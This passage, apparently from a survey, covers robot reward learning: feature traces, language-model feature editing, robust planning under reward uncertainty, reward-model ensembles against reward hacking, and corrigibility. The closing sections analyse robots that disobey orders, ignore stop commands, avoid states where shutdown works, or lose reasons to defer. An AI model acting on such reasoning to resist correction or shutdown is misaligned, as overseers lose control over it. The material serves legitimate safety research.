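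People are bad at giving exact numbers for how strongly a feature applies, but a trace asks only for an order. Each state on it should have at least as much of the feature as the states that follow. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, therefore contains 465 ordered pairs, although neighbouring states carry nearly the same information. A small network φ takes in the state and learns to reproduce the order. The probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′, written P(s ≻ s′), comes from the Bradley-Terry formula with φ in place of the reward. Training minimises

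−Σ log P(earlier ≻ later) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs within each trace. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. The second sum's terms are smallest when both probabilities are one half, so training gives all the starting states about the same high value and all the end states about the same low value. If a trace has to start where the feature is only partly present, the person can say so with a percentage.

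The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It works out how its planned motion would change if it followed the push, and updates the weights:

w ← w + α[Φ(corrected motion) − Φ(planned motion)]

Here α sets the step size. If the lap feature totals 4 along the planned motion and 1 along the corrected one, then with α = 0.1 its weight goes from 0 to −0.3. In the experiments, the robot changed only the weight of the feature the push changed most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time. This update keeps a single estimate of the weights, but a designer could also use the learned feature in Bayesian inference.

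An expert taught a network six features on a real seven-joint robot arm. Four traces were enough for the cup's height and for its distance from the laptop. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape. When the network received both positions and orientations, coincidences in the traces tended to make it rely on the wrong inputs, so the researchers used a rule that picked one kind of input for each feature.

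### Feature traces against deep inverse reinforcement learning

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues then compared FERL with a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The person didn't care about the cup's uprightness, which was one of the known features, and cared equally about the other known feature and the missing one. The missing feature was distance from the laptop in the first task, height above the table in the second and distance from the person in the third.

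The competing network had two layers of 128 units and learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its input was 27 numbers giving the three-dimensional positions of the arm's seven joints and of two objects. It also received the two known features, so it only had to learn the missing one. An expert gave the network up to ten demonstrations, chosen to be as informative as possible, and gave FERL up to ten traces plus pushes. The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces.

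| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | Squared error at 10,000 reachable states, with each reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | FERL better with any amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) |
| Behaviour accuracy | True reward of the motions each learned reward rated best, for 100 pairs of start and goal, relative to the best possible | FERL better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001) |
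| Test probability | Probability that each learned reward gave to 100 truly optimal motions, using the Boltzmann formula | Higher for FERL |

The methods differed much less in the arm's behaviour, which a user would notice more, than in reward error. Setting aside variation due to the task and the amount of data, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error but only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The reward test covered every position the arm could reach, including many bad ones that a good demonstration never visits but where a person deliberately starts a trace.

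FERL's error fell steadily as it received more traces, whereas the network's error showed no such trend up to ten demonstrations. The network's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received. More data might have fixed both problems. The true reward was a weighted sum of features that a person could demonstrate one at a time, which is the form FERL assumes.

The researchers also taught rewards from scratch, with one, two or three features. FERL received up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations to set the weights, and the network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. FERL's rewards were again more accurate overall. Its behaviour was not significantly better across all three tasks, because the network did just as well when only the cup's height mattered, but the difference was significant without that task.

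Novices got weaker results. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). When the robot lacked only one feature, a novice's version of it produced a more accurate reward than the deep network did (p < 0.0001). But when all the reward's features came from novices, FERL had no significant advantage.

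This comparison gave the deep network an advantage, because it learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, and the researchers told the novices which features to teach. Someone at home would have to work out which feature was missing before they could teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that a person may know what they want, such as comfort, without knowing how to demonstrate it.

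### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Pulling the arm away from the laptop may also pull it away from a cup next to the laptop, and every trace that starts there will have the same problem. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person move the laptop instead. The robot's motion replays unchanged while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the cup hasn't moved, the motion must have become acceptable because the laptop moved.

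They tested this with a cup beside a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. Every network they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects from traces made by moving the robot. When the traces were made by moving the laptop instead, a network whose inputs described each object's type, properties and position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the right one. Two networks that had to infer such relations learned to avoid too wide an area. The original FERL network couldn't link the feature to the laptop because it received only positions.

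The result is useful evidence that edits can separate objects that the arm's movements can't. However, the researchers made all the traces themselves and measured the error in the learned feature, not in the robot's behaviour. They also argue that edits could teach preferences about how two objects on the table are arranged, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. Moving the arm doesn't affect that arrangement, and none of their three tests covered a preference of that kind. One test covered avoiding the laptop only when carrying an open cup, but it used traces made by moving the robot, so any success came from the richer inputs. A user study is still to come, and it will need to test whether people find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging their own table.

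### Asking which motions are alike

Some people can't break what they care about into features they could teach separately. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give them the easier task of watching a robot make three motions and picking the two that are most alike. Two motions should seem alike if they match on everything that matters to the person, even if the robot's arm moves quite differently.

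A network turns each motion into a short list of numbers. Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person says that A and B are alike and C is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + m, 0) + max(d(B,A) − d(B,C) + m, 0)

where m is a margin. With m = 1 and distances of 0.5 between A and B, 1 between A and C and 2 between B and C, the loss is 0.5 + 0. Training then moves A closer to B and further from C. The robot afterwards keeps this description of motion fixed and learns each person's reward from preference queries.

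The method needs many similarity answers. In a simulated arm task where each motion was recorded as 2,037 numbers, a description learned from 100 answers was no better than an untrained network. With 1,000 answers, it led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives, including networks pretrained on the same number of preference answers. An untrained network often beat these pretrained networks, probably because they had learned features that only happened to fit the preferences used in training.

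In a study with real people, ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a simpler task with two features. The researchers trained one description on the pooled answers. It predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network and also improved predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025). The improvement was similar for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training, so a company could collect the answers once and spare later users the work. Each new user would still have to answer preference queries; the study used 70 per person for training.

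The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Participants saw three-dimensional motions on a flat screen, and some judged them differently from different angles. Some participants also struggled when two motions matched on height and another two matched on distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which feature mattered more. The researchers had described both features beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether similarity questions can reveal a concern that someone has never put into words. The learned numbers also have no names, so a designer can't easily check what they measure.

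### Letting a language model name the missing feature

A demonstration may be enough if a language model can guess the reason for it. The method that Peng, Li and colleagues tested with GPT-4o, called ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best motion under its current reward.
2. The language model receives this motion and the person's demonstration, and names one feature that explains why the demonstration is better.
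3. The language model writes code to calculate the feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
4. The robot infers the weights again from the demonstrations. If its new motion is still too far from what the person showed, it returns to the first step.

The person only has to demonstrate the task, and doesn't need to know that a feature is missing. On the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, ALGAE scored 0.90 for keeping the cup away from the laptop after the goal had moved, but 0.73 for keeping the cup upright, 0.68 for keeping it near the table and 0.66 for keeping it away from a person. For the last feature, simply asking GPT-4o to write the whole reward, including the weights, scored 0.67. The prompt also said that the cup was fragile and might slip, which strongly suggests that it should stay low.

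The researchers then tried three tasks on Spot, a walking robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each. In one, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE again did better than asking the language model for a complete reward. The margin was wider than in simulation because the cluttered room led the language model to include irrelevant objects.

The fourth step is the weak point because the program decided when to stop by comparing the two motions using the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. The person would instead have to watch each new attempt and say whether it was good enough. If they were too strict, or if the robot's motion differed from theirs for a trivial reason, the language model would keep generating features to explain the difference, and ALGAE has no way to remove them.

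### Adding, broadening and removing features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) introduces a method called FLEX that can remove and broaden features as well as add them. The person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three edits, in a fixed order:

1. **Add.** If no existing feature covers the correction, the language model names a new one and writes code for it.
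2. **Generalise.** The language model infers the purpose behind the correction and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
3. **Mask.** The language model considers each feature in turn and removes those that don't matter.

The correction determines which features are on the list. Demonstrations still determine the weights, so the person has to provide both.

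The researchers tested FLEX in small simulated grids, with seven scenarios that needed different edits. In one scenario, the correction was about not getting burned on the stove, but the robot should also have avoided a hot kettle and ignored a fridge. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can think of and then removes some, and with a single request to the language model for a new list. All four methods used GPT-4o. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over five random layouts.

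| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds only) | Long list, then removal | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

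The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own edits, so a high score for FLEX is unsurprising, and the table doesn't show how often real corrections need each edit. The single request's scores, in the third column, are more informative. That request could have produced any of these lists, but its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 with no obvious pattern. Dividing the work into separate steps therefore made the same language model more dependable.

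In separate tests of 105 trials each, the steps had error rates of 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If the errors were independent, about 17% of single corrections and about 61% of sequences of five corrections would contain at least one error. Some errors would not affect the robot's motion, and later corrections could fix others. A newer language model would probably make fewer errors.

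### What happens over several corrections

A user will correct the robot many times, in scenes that keep changing. The researchers therefore ran sequences of five corrections with a simulated arm, carrying the feature list over from one stage to the next. This was the sequence for an arm carrying coffee:

| Stage | Scene | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
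| 2 | A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronics |

At the fourth stage, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The person sees good behaviour and has no reason to correct the robot, so the fault stays hidden until the laptop is gone. The same kind of coincidence can hide a missing feature from the β test, and language doesn't help until the person notices something wrong.

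FLEX reached a high score after one or two corrections and kept it in both earlier and later scenes. The other methods got worse with more corrections. Their lists accumulated features that no longer mattered, such as the bowl, so they had to estimate more weights from the same few demonstrations. The same pattern held on an arm carrying a lit candle and on one carrying a bowling ball.

Twelve people, five with little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person tried FLEX, ALGAE and the method that starts with a long list, giving five corrections to each. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change (p = 0.047). FLEX had the highest average rating on all five measures, but its advantage over the long-list method was statistically significant only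 for understanding (p = 0.031). Differences in ease of use were not significant.

Participants watched a simulated arm because some of the competing methods made it move erratically. The researchers chose the preference for them and showed them the ideal motion next to the robot's, which made it much easier to say what was wrong. When the researchers later combined these typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX still learned a good reward by the end of each sequence, so it can handle the way people phrase things.

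FLEX fails in several situations that would be common in a home. It relies on common sense to interpret a correction, so it works well for widely shared preferences but not for unusual ones. If someone wants coffee kept away from one particular chair for sentimental reasons, the language model may apply that to all furniture. If someone dislikes a motion because it feels hurried or intrusive, they may be unable to name any object or property. FLEX also doesn't use corrections as evidence about the weights. If the list already contains the laptop, "Stay even further away from the laptop" adds nothing, and the person has to give another demonstration.

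Generalising also depends on how the objects are labelled. In the experiments, each object came with a list of properties, and the laptop and phone shared two, "metal" and "electronic". If the language model chose "metal", the robot would also avoid other metal objects, such as spoons.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles narrow features without editing them. A language model infers the purpose of the demonstrations, then judges whether a new object plays the same part as a familiar one. If someone has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot treats modelling clay like the paintbrush and applies its existing reward. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the meaning of their names, which would pair the paintbrush with a dish scrubber or a toothbrush. The person doesn't need to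 do anything after the demonstrations. But the approach depends on inferring the purpose correctly, and it can't help with a property that played no part in the original reward.

### Using an instruction to constrain a network

Language can also tell a network what to ignore, which lets the designer keep the network's flexibility and still reduce the number of demonstrations. *Masked IRL* trains one reward network for many preferences. Its input is an instruction plus 19 numbers describing the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table. For each demonstration, a language model reads the instruction and marks every number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

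Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(state with number j changed at random) − r(state)|

where mⱼ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one. If the instruction concerns only the laptop, and a random change in the table's height changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces the network's sensitivity to the table unless the demonstrations strongly support it.

A simpler method sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. This also worked well with perfect masks, but it did badly with the language model's masks. One wrong mark removes information that the network can't recover, whereas the penalty only discourages the network from using information marked irrelevant. In simulation, a network that used the instruction as an ordinary input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty's results.

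People often give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". *Masked IRL* has a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and suggest what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. With vague instructions, 47% of the numbers marked relevant were irrelevant, and clarification reduced this to about 30%. However, the share of relevant numbers that the masks missed rose from 9% to 12%. Missing a relevant number is worse than including an irrelevant one, but the rewards still improved.

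On a real arm, the motions chosen with the language model's masks lost 45% less reward than those chosen by the network without masks. A new user could get such a motion just by giving an instruction, but two experts first had to give 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences to train the network.

The penalty could also make an incomplete instruction more harmful. Suppose a person says "Stay away from the laptop" and demonstrates a path that also avoids their lap. The mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, so training discourages the network from using it, even though the demonstration contains evidence that the person cares about it. An unmasked network might learn this preference.

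### Adjusting a feature to the situation

A feature can also be right in some situations and wrong in others, as with distance from the stove, which matters only when the stove is hot. The small networks that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attach to named features can correct such a feature. When the stove is cold, the network should give the same output whether the arm is near or far. The person's weight on stove distance can then stay the same when the stove heats up.

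When the person compares scenes to train such a network, "no difference" answers are particularly useful because they teach it which changes to ignore. If the robot only asked about scenes with hot stoves, it would never learn that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter.

Every feature that depends on the situation needs its own set of comparisons, perhaps 25 to 100. But once learned, an adjusted feature works in other tasks and alongside new features, so the person doesn't have to teach it again when their priorities change.

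The person must also know which feature to adjust, and the robot's state must contain whatever the adjustment depends on. A robot that doesn't measure the stove's temperature can't learn that hot stoves are different, no matter how many comparisons it gets. If the person cares about something that isn't on the list of features, the robot can't offer a comparison about it until somebody adds it.

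## Acting on a reward that may be wrong

After the person has corrected the feature list, the robot still has to move the cup using a reward that may be wrong. If it has learned a single reward, it can only score each motion and take the best. A posterior gives each motion a range of scores, one for each reward that is still plausible. The robot can use that range to avoid a motion that might go badly, or to ask before it moves. The posterior makes no difference if the same motion scores best under every plausible reward, because the robot will take that motion anyway.

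### Three ways to choose a motion

Suppose the direct motion across the table has effort 2 and laptop intrusion 4, and the detour has effort 4 and intrusion 0. The robot's model has the correct value for the person's effort weight, −1, and assigns a 90% probability to a laptop weight of 0 and a 10% probability to a laptop weight of −3.

| Option | Reward if the laptop weight is 0 | Reward if it is −3 | Expected reward | Worst case |
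|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct motion | −2 | −14 | −3.2 | −14 |
| Detour | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Ask, then take the better motion | −2 | −4 | −2.2 | −4 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct motion, and one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Asking raises the expected reward by 1, so it is worthwhile if the person's loss from the interruption is smaller than that. The table assumes a perfectly reliable answer. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, asking raises the expected reward by 0.79.

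Maximising expected reward makes no use of the spread. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that it is equivalent to planning with the average reward. The average laptop weight here is −0.3, so the robot makes the same choice as it would if it were certain the weight was −0.3.

Worst-case planning does use the spread, but its result depends on which outcome counts as zero, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe. If the robot measures every reward relative to the direct motion, the detour is 2 worse under the first hypothesis and 10 better under the second. The detour's worst case is then −2 and the direct motion's is 0, so a robot planning for the worst case drives the coffee past the laptop. The designer therefore has to choose the reference point.

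A designer can also blend the two rules. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called BROIL, which maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward over the worst few per cent of hypotheses)

They argue that a car planning only for the worst case might never merge onto a busy highway. If the second term uses the worst 5%, the coffee robot takes the detour unless λ is above about 0.93.

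In a test of BROIL on a small grid of white and red cells, the robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells, so it couldn't tell how bad red cells were. With λ = 1, it took a shortcut through them. With λ = 0 and rewards measured relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. With λ = 0 but without that comparison, it still cut through one red cell, since white cells might be bad too. The reference point therefore mattered as much as the amount of caution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to robots that don't know in advance how their actions will affect the world.

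The most informative question a robot can ask isn't always the most useful one. If the robot were unsure whether the laptop weight was −1 or −3, an answer could remove a lot of uncertainty, but the robot would take the detour either way. For this reason, a robot using the method of Myers and colleagues, described earlier, asks only when it expects an answer to improve its behaviour enough. They also ran the method on a real arm, which moved an object to a place the person preferred.

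The method only approximates the value of an answer. It assumes the robot won't ask anything else during the same run, which makes the current question look more valuable. It also plans as if the remaining uncertainty won't matter later. Myers and colleagues argue that these two errors may partly cancel, because the robot can usually ask again when the uncertainty starts to matter.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

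A designer who writes a reward by hand usually tests it in a few scenes and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. Inverse reward design treats the result as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the scenes they had in mind:

P(stated weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·Φ̃)

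Here Φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that the stated weights produce in those training scenes. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights. Calculating it exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses only a sample of these rewards. Another applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with features Φ̃.

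The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps included 5% lava, which the stated reward did not penalise. Any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so the posterior over that weight stayed wide. A robot that planned for the worst case went around the lava, while one that took the stated reward literally could drive through it.

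In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. After training, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Nothing in training showed which sensor the designer's intentions depended on, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Similar coincidences misled Tien and colleagues' reward networks, but here the posterior kept both explanations.

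The robot in these two versions had features for each type of terrain. In two harder versions, it received 50 raw numbers per cell and had no lava detector. When the stated reward was a weighted sum of the raw numbers, the robot still avoided lava, because some of the plausible weightings penalised it. The task became much harder for every method when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target.

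Planning with the worst reward chosen separately at each step was also more reliable than planning with one worst reward for the whole path, probably because no single sampled reward then had to supply the worst case for every terrain. The best reference point was the average feature list from training, but the test maps closely resembled the training maps, so that choice might not work as well elsewhere.

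These were small simulations with a simulated designer. The robot's caution also makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold, so it might hardly move in a kitchen full of new objects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the robot proposes new scenes in which the stated reward might fail, so the designer can revise it before the robot meets such a scene. The paper tests this method in a simplified driving simulation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the same idea and reports less work for designers and better performance.

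### A posterior over the last layer of a network

Most Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, which is impractical when the input is video. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this with a method called Bayesian REX:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to turn each image into 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action came between two images, how far apart in time they were, and which demonstration was better.
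2. Freeze the network and treat the 64 numbers as features.
3. Use people's rankings of the demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula and Metropolis-Hastings sampling to get a posterior over the 64 weights.

The network processes each demonstration only once, and evaluating each new candidate then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons among 12 demonstrations, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours per sample on a powerful graphics processor.

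They tested the method on five Atari games, hiding the score from the program but using it to rank the demonstrations. On average, policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in each of the five games. In three games, these policies also beat a method that learned a single reward from the same demonstrations.

The posterior can also give a lower bound on how well a policy will do. The program measures the policy's average features once, multiplies them by each sampled set of weights, and takes the 5th percentile of the results. The table shows some of these bounds. "Best trained policy" means the highest-scoring of four policies the researchers partly trained on the true score.

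| Game and policy | Predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, best trained policy | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, doing nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

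In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps, so a predicted reward of about 0.001 per step adds up to more than any trained policy earned. The uncertainty adds up too, so the bound shows that the policy is risky. In Breakout, the bound was far lower for an excellent policy than for a useless one, probably because no demonstration had come close to the excellent policy's score. In Seaquest, the bound failed completely. Doing nothing earned a total of 842 or more under at least 95% of the sampled rewards.

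More feedback fixed both failures. In Seaquest, adding one ranked example of doing nothing lowered the do-nothing policy's bound to −578.2. In Breakout, ranking one example of each policy raised the excellent policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the useless one's to −13.5. The bounds are therefore more useful for finding behaviour to ask people about than for certifying that a policy is safe. Brown and colleagues note that the bounds hold only if the learned features are good, the sampling has worked and the rankings are accurate.

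An ensemble of five reward networks correctly rejected doing nothing in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider its bound was lower for the best of the four trained policies than for the worst. Another common approximation, which randomly switches off parts of one network, rated doing nothing in Seaquest far above every real policy. None of these methods was reliable in every game.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrations without rankings and can handle raw images. It infers a posterior over the long-term value of each action, then derives the reward from that value in a single calculation. It also tracks correlations between states, so it can represent one unknown fact that affects many steps. The method still learns only from the states it receives, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states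 that the demonstrator didn't visit, such as those the robot reaches with its current policy.

Developers of language models use ensembles similarly, to stop a model from exploiting errors in its learned reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three rules for combining the networks' scores. Suppose five networks score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, and all five score another answer 2. Taking the average favours the first answer, 2.6 to 2, because of a single faulty network. Taking the lowest score favours the second answer, 2 to 1. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the average also favours the second, 2 to about 1.6. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies a similar penalty using one network's estimate of its own uncertainty. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that methods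 that measure uncertainty about preferences typically ignore it once they start training the policy.

### When a robot should follow orders

A person who sees the arm heading for the laptop may tell it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that an uncertain robot has a reason to allow this if the person is fairly rational. In the coffee example, the direct motion has a 90% chance of being 2 better than the detour and a 10% chance of being 10 worse, so its expected advantage is 0.8. If the person vetoes it exactly when it is worse, the expected advantage rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A robot certain of the reward would see no benefit in the veto. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is only partly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch working.

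Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that receives ordinary orders. In each round, a person who sometimes errs ordered one of ten actions, and the robot decided whether to obey. They proved that a robot that infers the person's weights from the orders, and then takes the best action under the posterior mean, never has a lower expected reward than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person is always right. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. When the person errs more, the robot has more room to improve on obedience, but it also learns more slowly from the orders.

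The proof requires the robot to have the right model. When the simulated robot lacked features, it disobeyed too often, and when it had irrelevant ones, it obeyed more than it would have with the right features. For example, suppose the robot's model has only two features, closeness to the laptop and height, and three motions have values of (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). No weighted sum makes the middle motion the single best. If the person orders that motion because it keeps the coffee away from their lap, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. An extra feature, even an irrelevant one, gives the robot another way to explain the order.

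A robot can check whether its reward model is missing features. It obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out the most likely weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed using those weights. With the right features, it should almost always have obeyed. If it would have disobeyed too often, it obeys all later orders too. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

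The check works only if there are more options than the features can explain. With ten randomly generated options and nine or more features, each option is the best under some set of weights, so the robot could explain any order. A long feature list weakens both this check and the one based on a low β.

The check also requires the robot to use the most likely weights instead of a posterior. Milli and colleagues proved that such a robot obeys a first order whenever any robot of this kind would. Its choices don't depend on the assumed β, because changing β only rescales its estimate. With a posterior, β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior, so a wrong β can change what the robot does. A single estimate can therefore be safer than the full Bayesian calculation when the model is doubtful.

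### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

All of these forms of caution depend on which rewards the robot can represent. If the coffee robot has no feature for the person's body, a motion over their lap and a motion beside it can have identical features, so every sample from the posterior gives them the same reward. The two motions then have the same worst case, and asking the person about the difference appears worthless. Inverse reward design avoided lava without a lava detector only because lava changed the numbers the robot could see, and some weighting of those numbers penalised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work otherwise, for example if the robot saw only the colour of each cell.

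The same problem affects obedience. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an uncertain machine may prefer to learn its goal by observing people instead of letting them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. This would be harmless if it had learned the right goal, but all the goals it considered may have been wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best.

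*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases lower the expected result by 2.5, more than the other cases add.

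Adding a stop command doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because the faulty robot still calculates a higher reward for carrying on. If the command overrides the robot's decision, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But in another version of the game, the faulty robot avoided the states where the command worked. Rewarding the robot for stopping made even the correct robot shut itself down.

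Carey also criticised the ten-order check. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check and then do harm.

One reply is that the robot in this example is completely certain of its formula. Suppose instead that it gave the correct formula a 1% probability and assumed that a person choosing between "carry on" and "stop" errs once in 200 times. After an order to stop, it would give a 50% probability to the case in which carrying on loses 50. Its expected reward for carrying on would be about −11, so it would stop. Allowing even a small probability of the right kind of error can therefore restore obedience. Carey answers that designers can't foresee every kind of error, and that reasoning over all possible rewards and worlds is intractable.

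Later work makes the conditions for obedience more precise. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot that infers preferences will follow shutdown requests under four conditions. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily, and another is that the robot knows everything the person has observed. The coffee robot fails that last condition if the person sees the cup approaching their lap and the robot doesn't measure the cup's distance from it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open how its results depend on the prior and whether designers could build priors that favour deferring to people.

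*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether such robots' occasional disobedience is a feature or a bug. For now, the two sides recommend similar things. Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can stop the robot even if its prior, features and reward are all wrong. On a robot arm, this could be a switch that cuts power to the motors, although the person would have to notice the cup in time to protect their lap.
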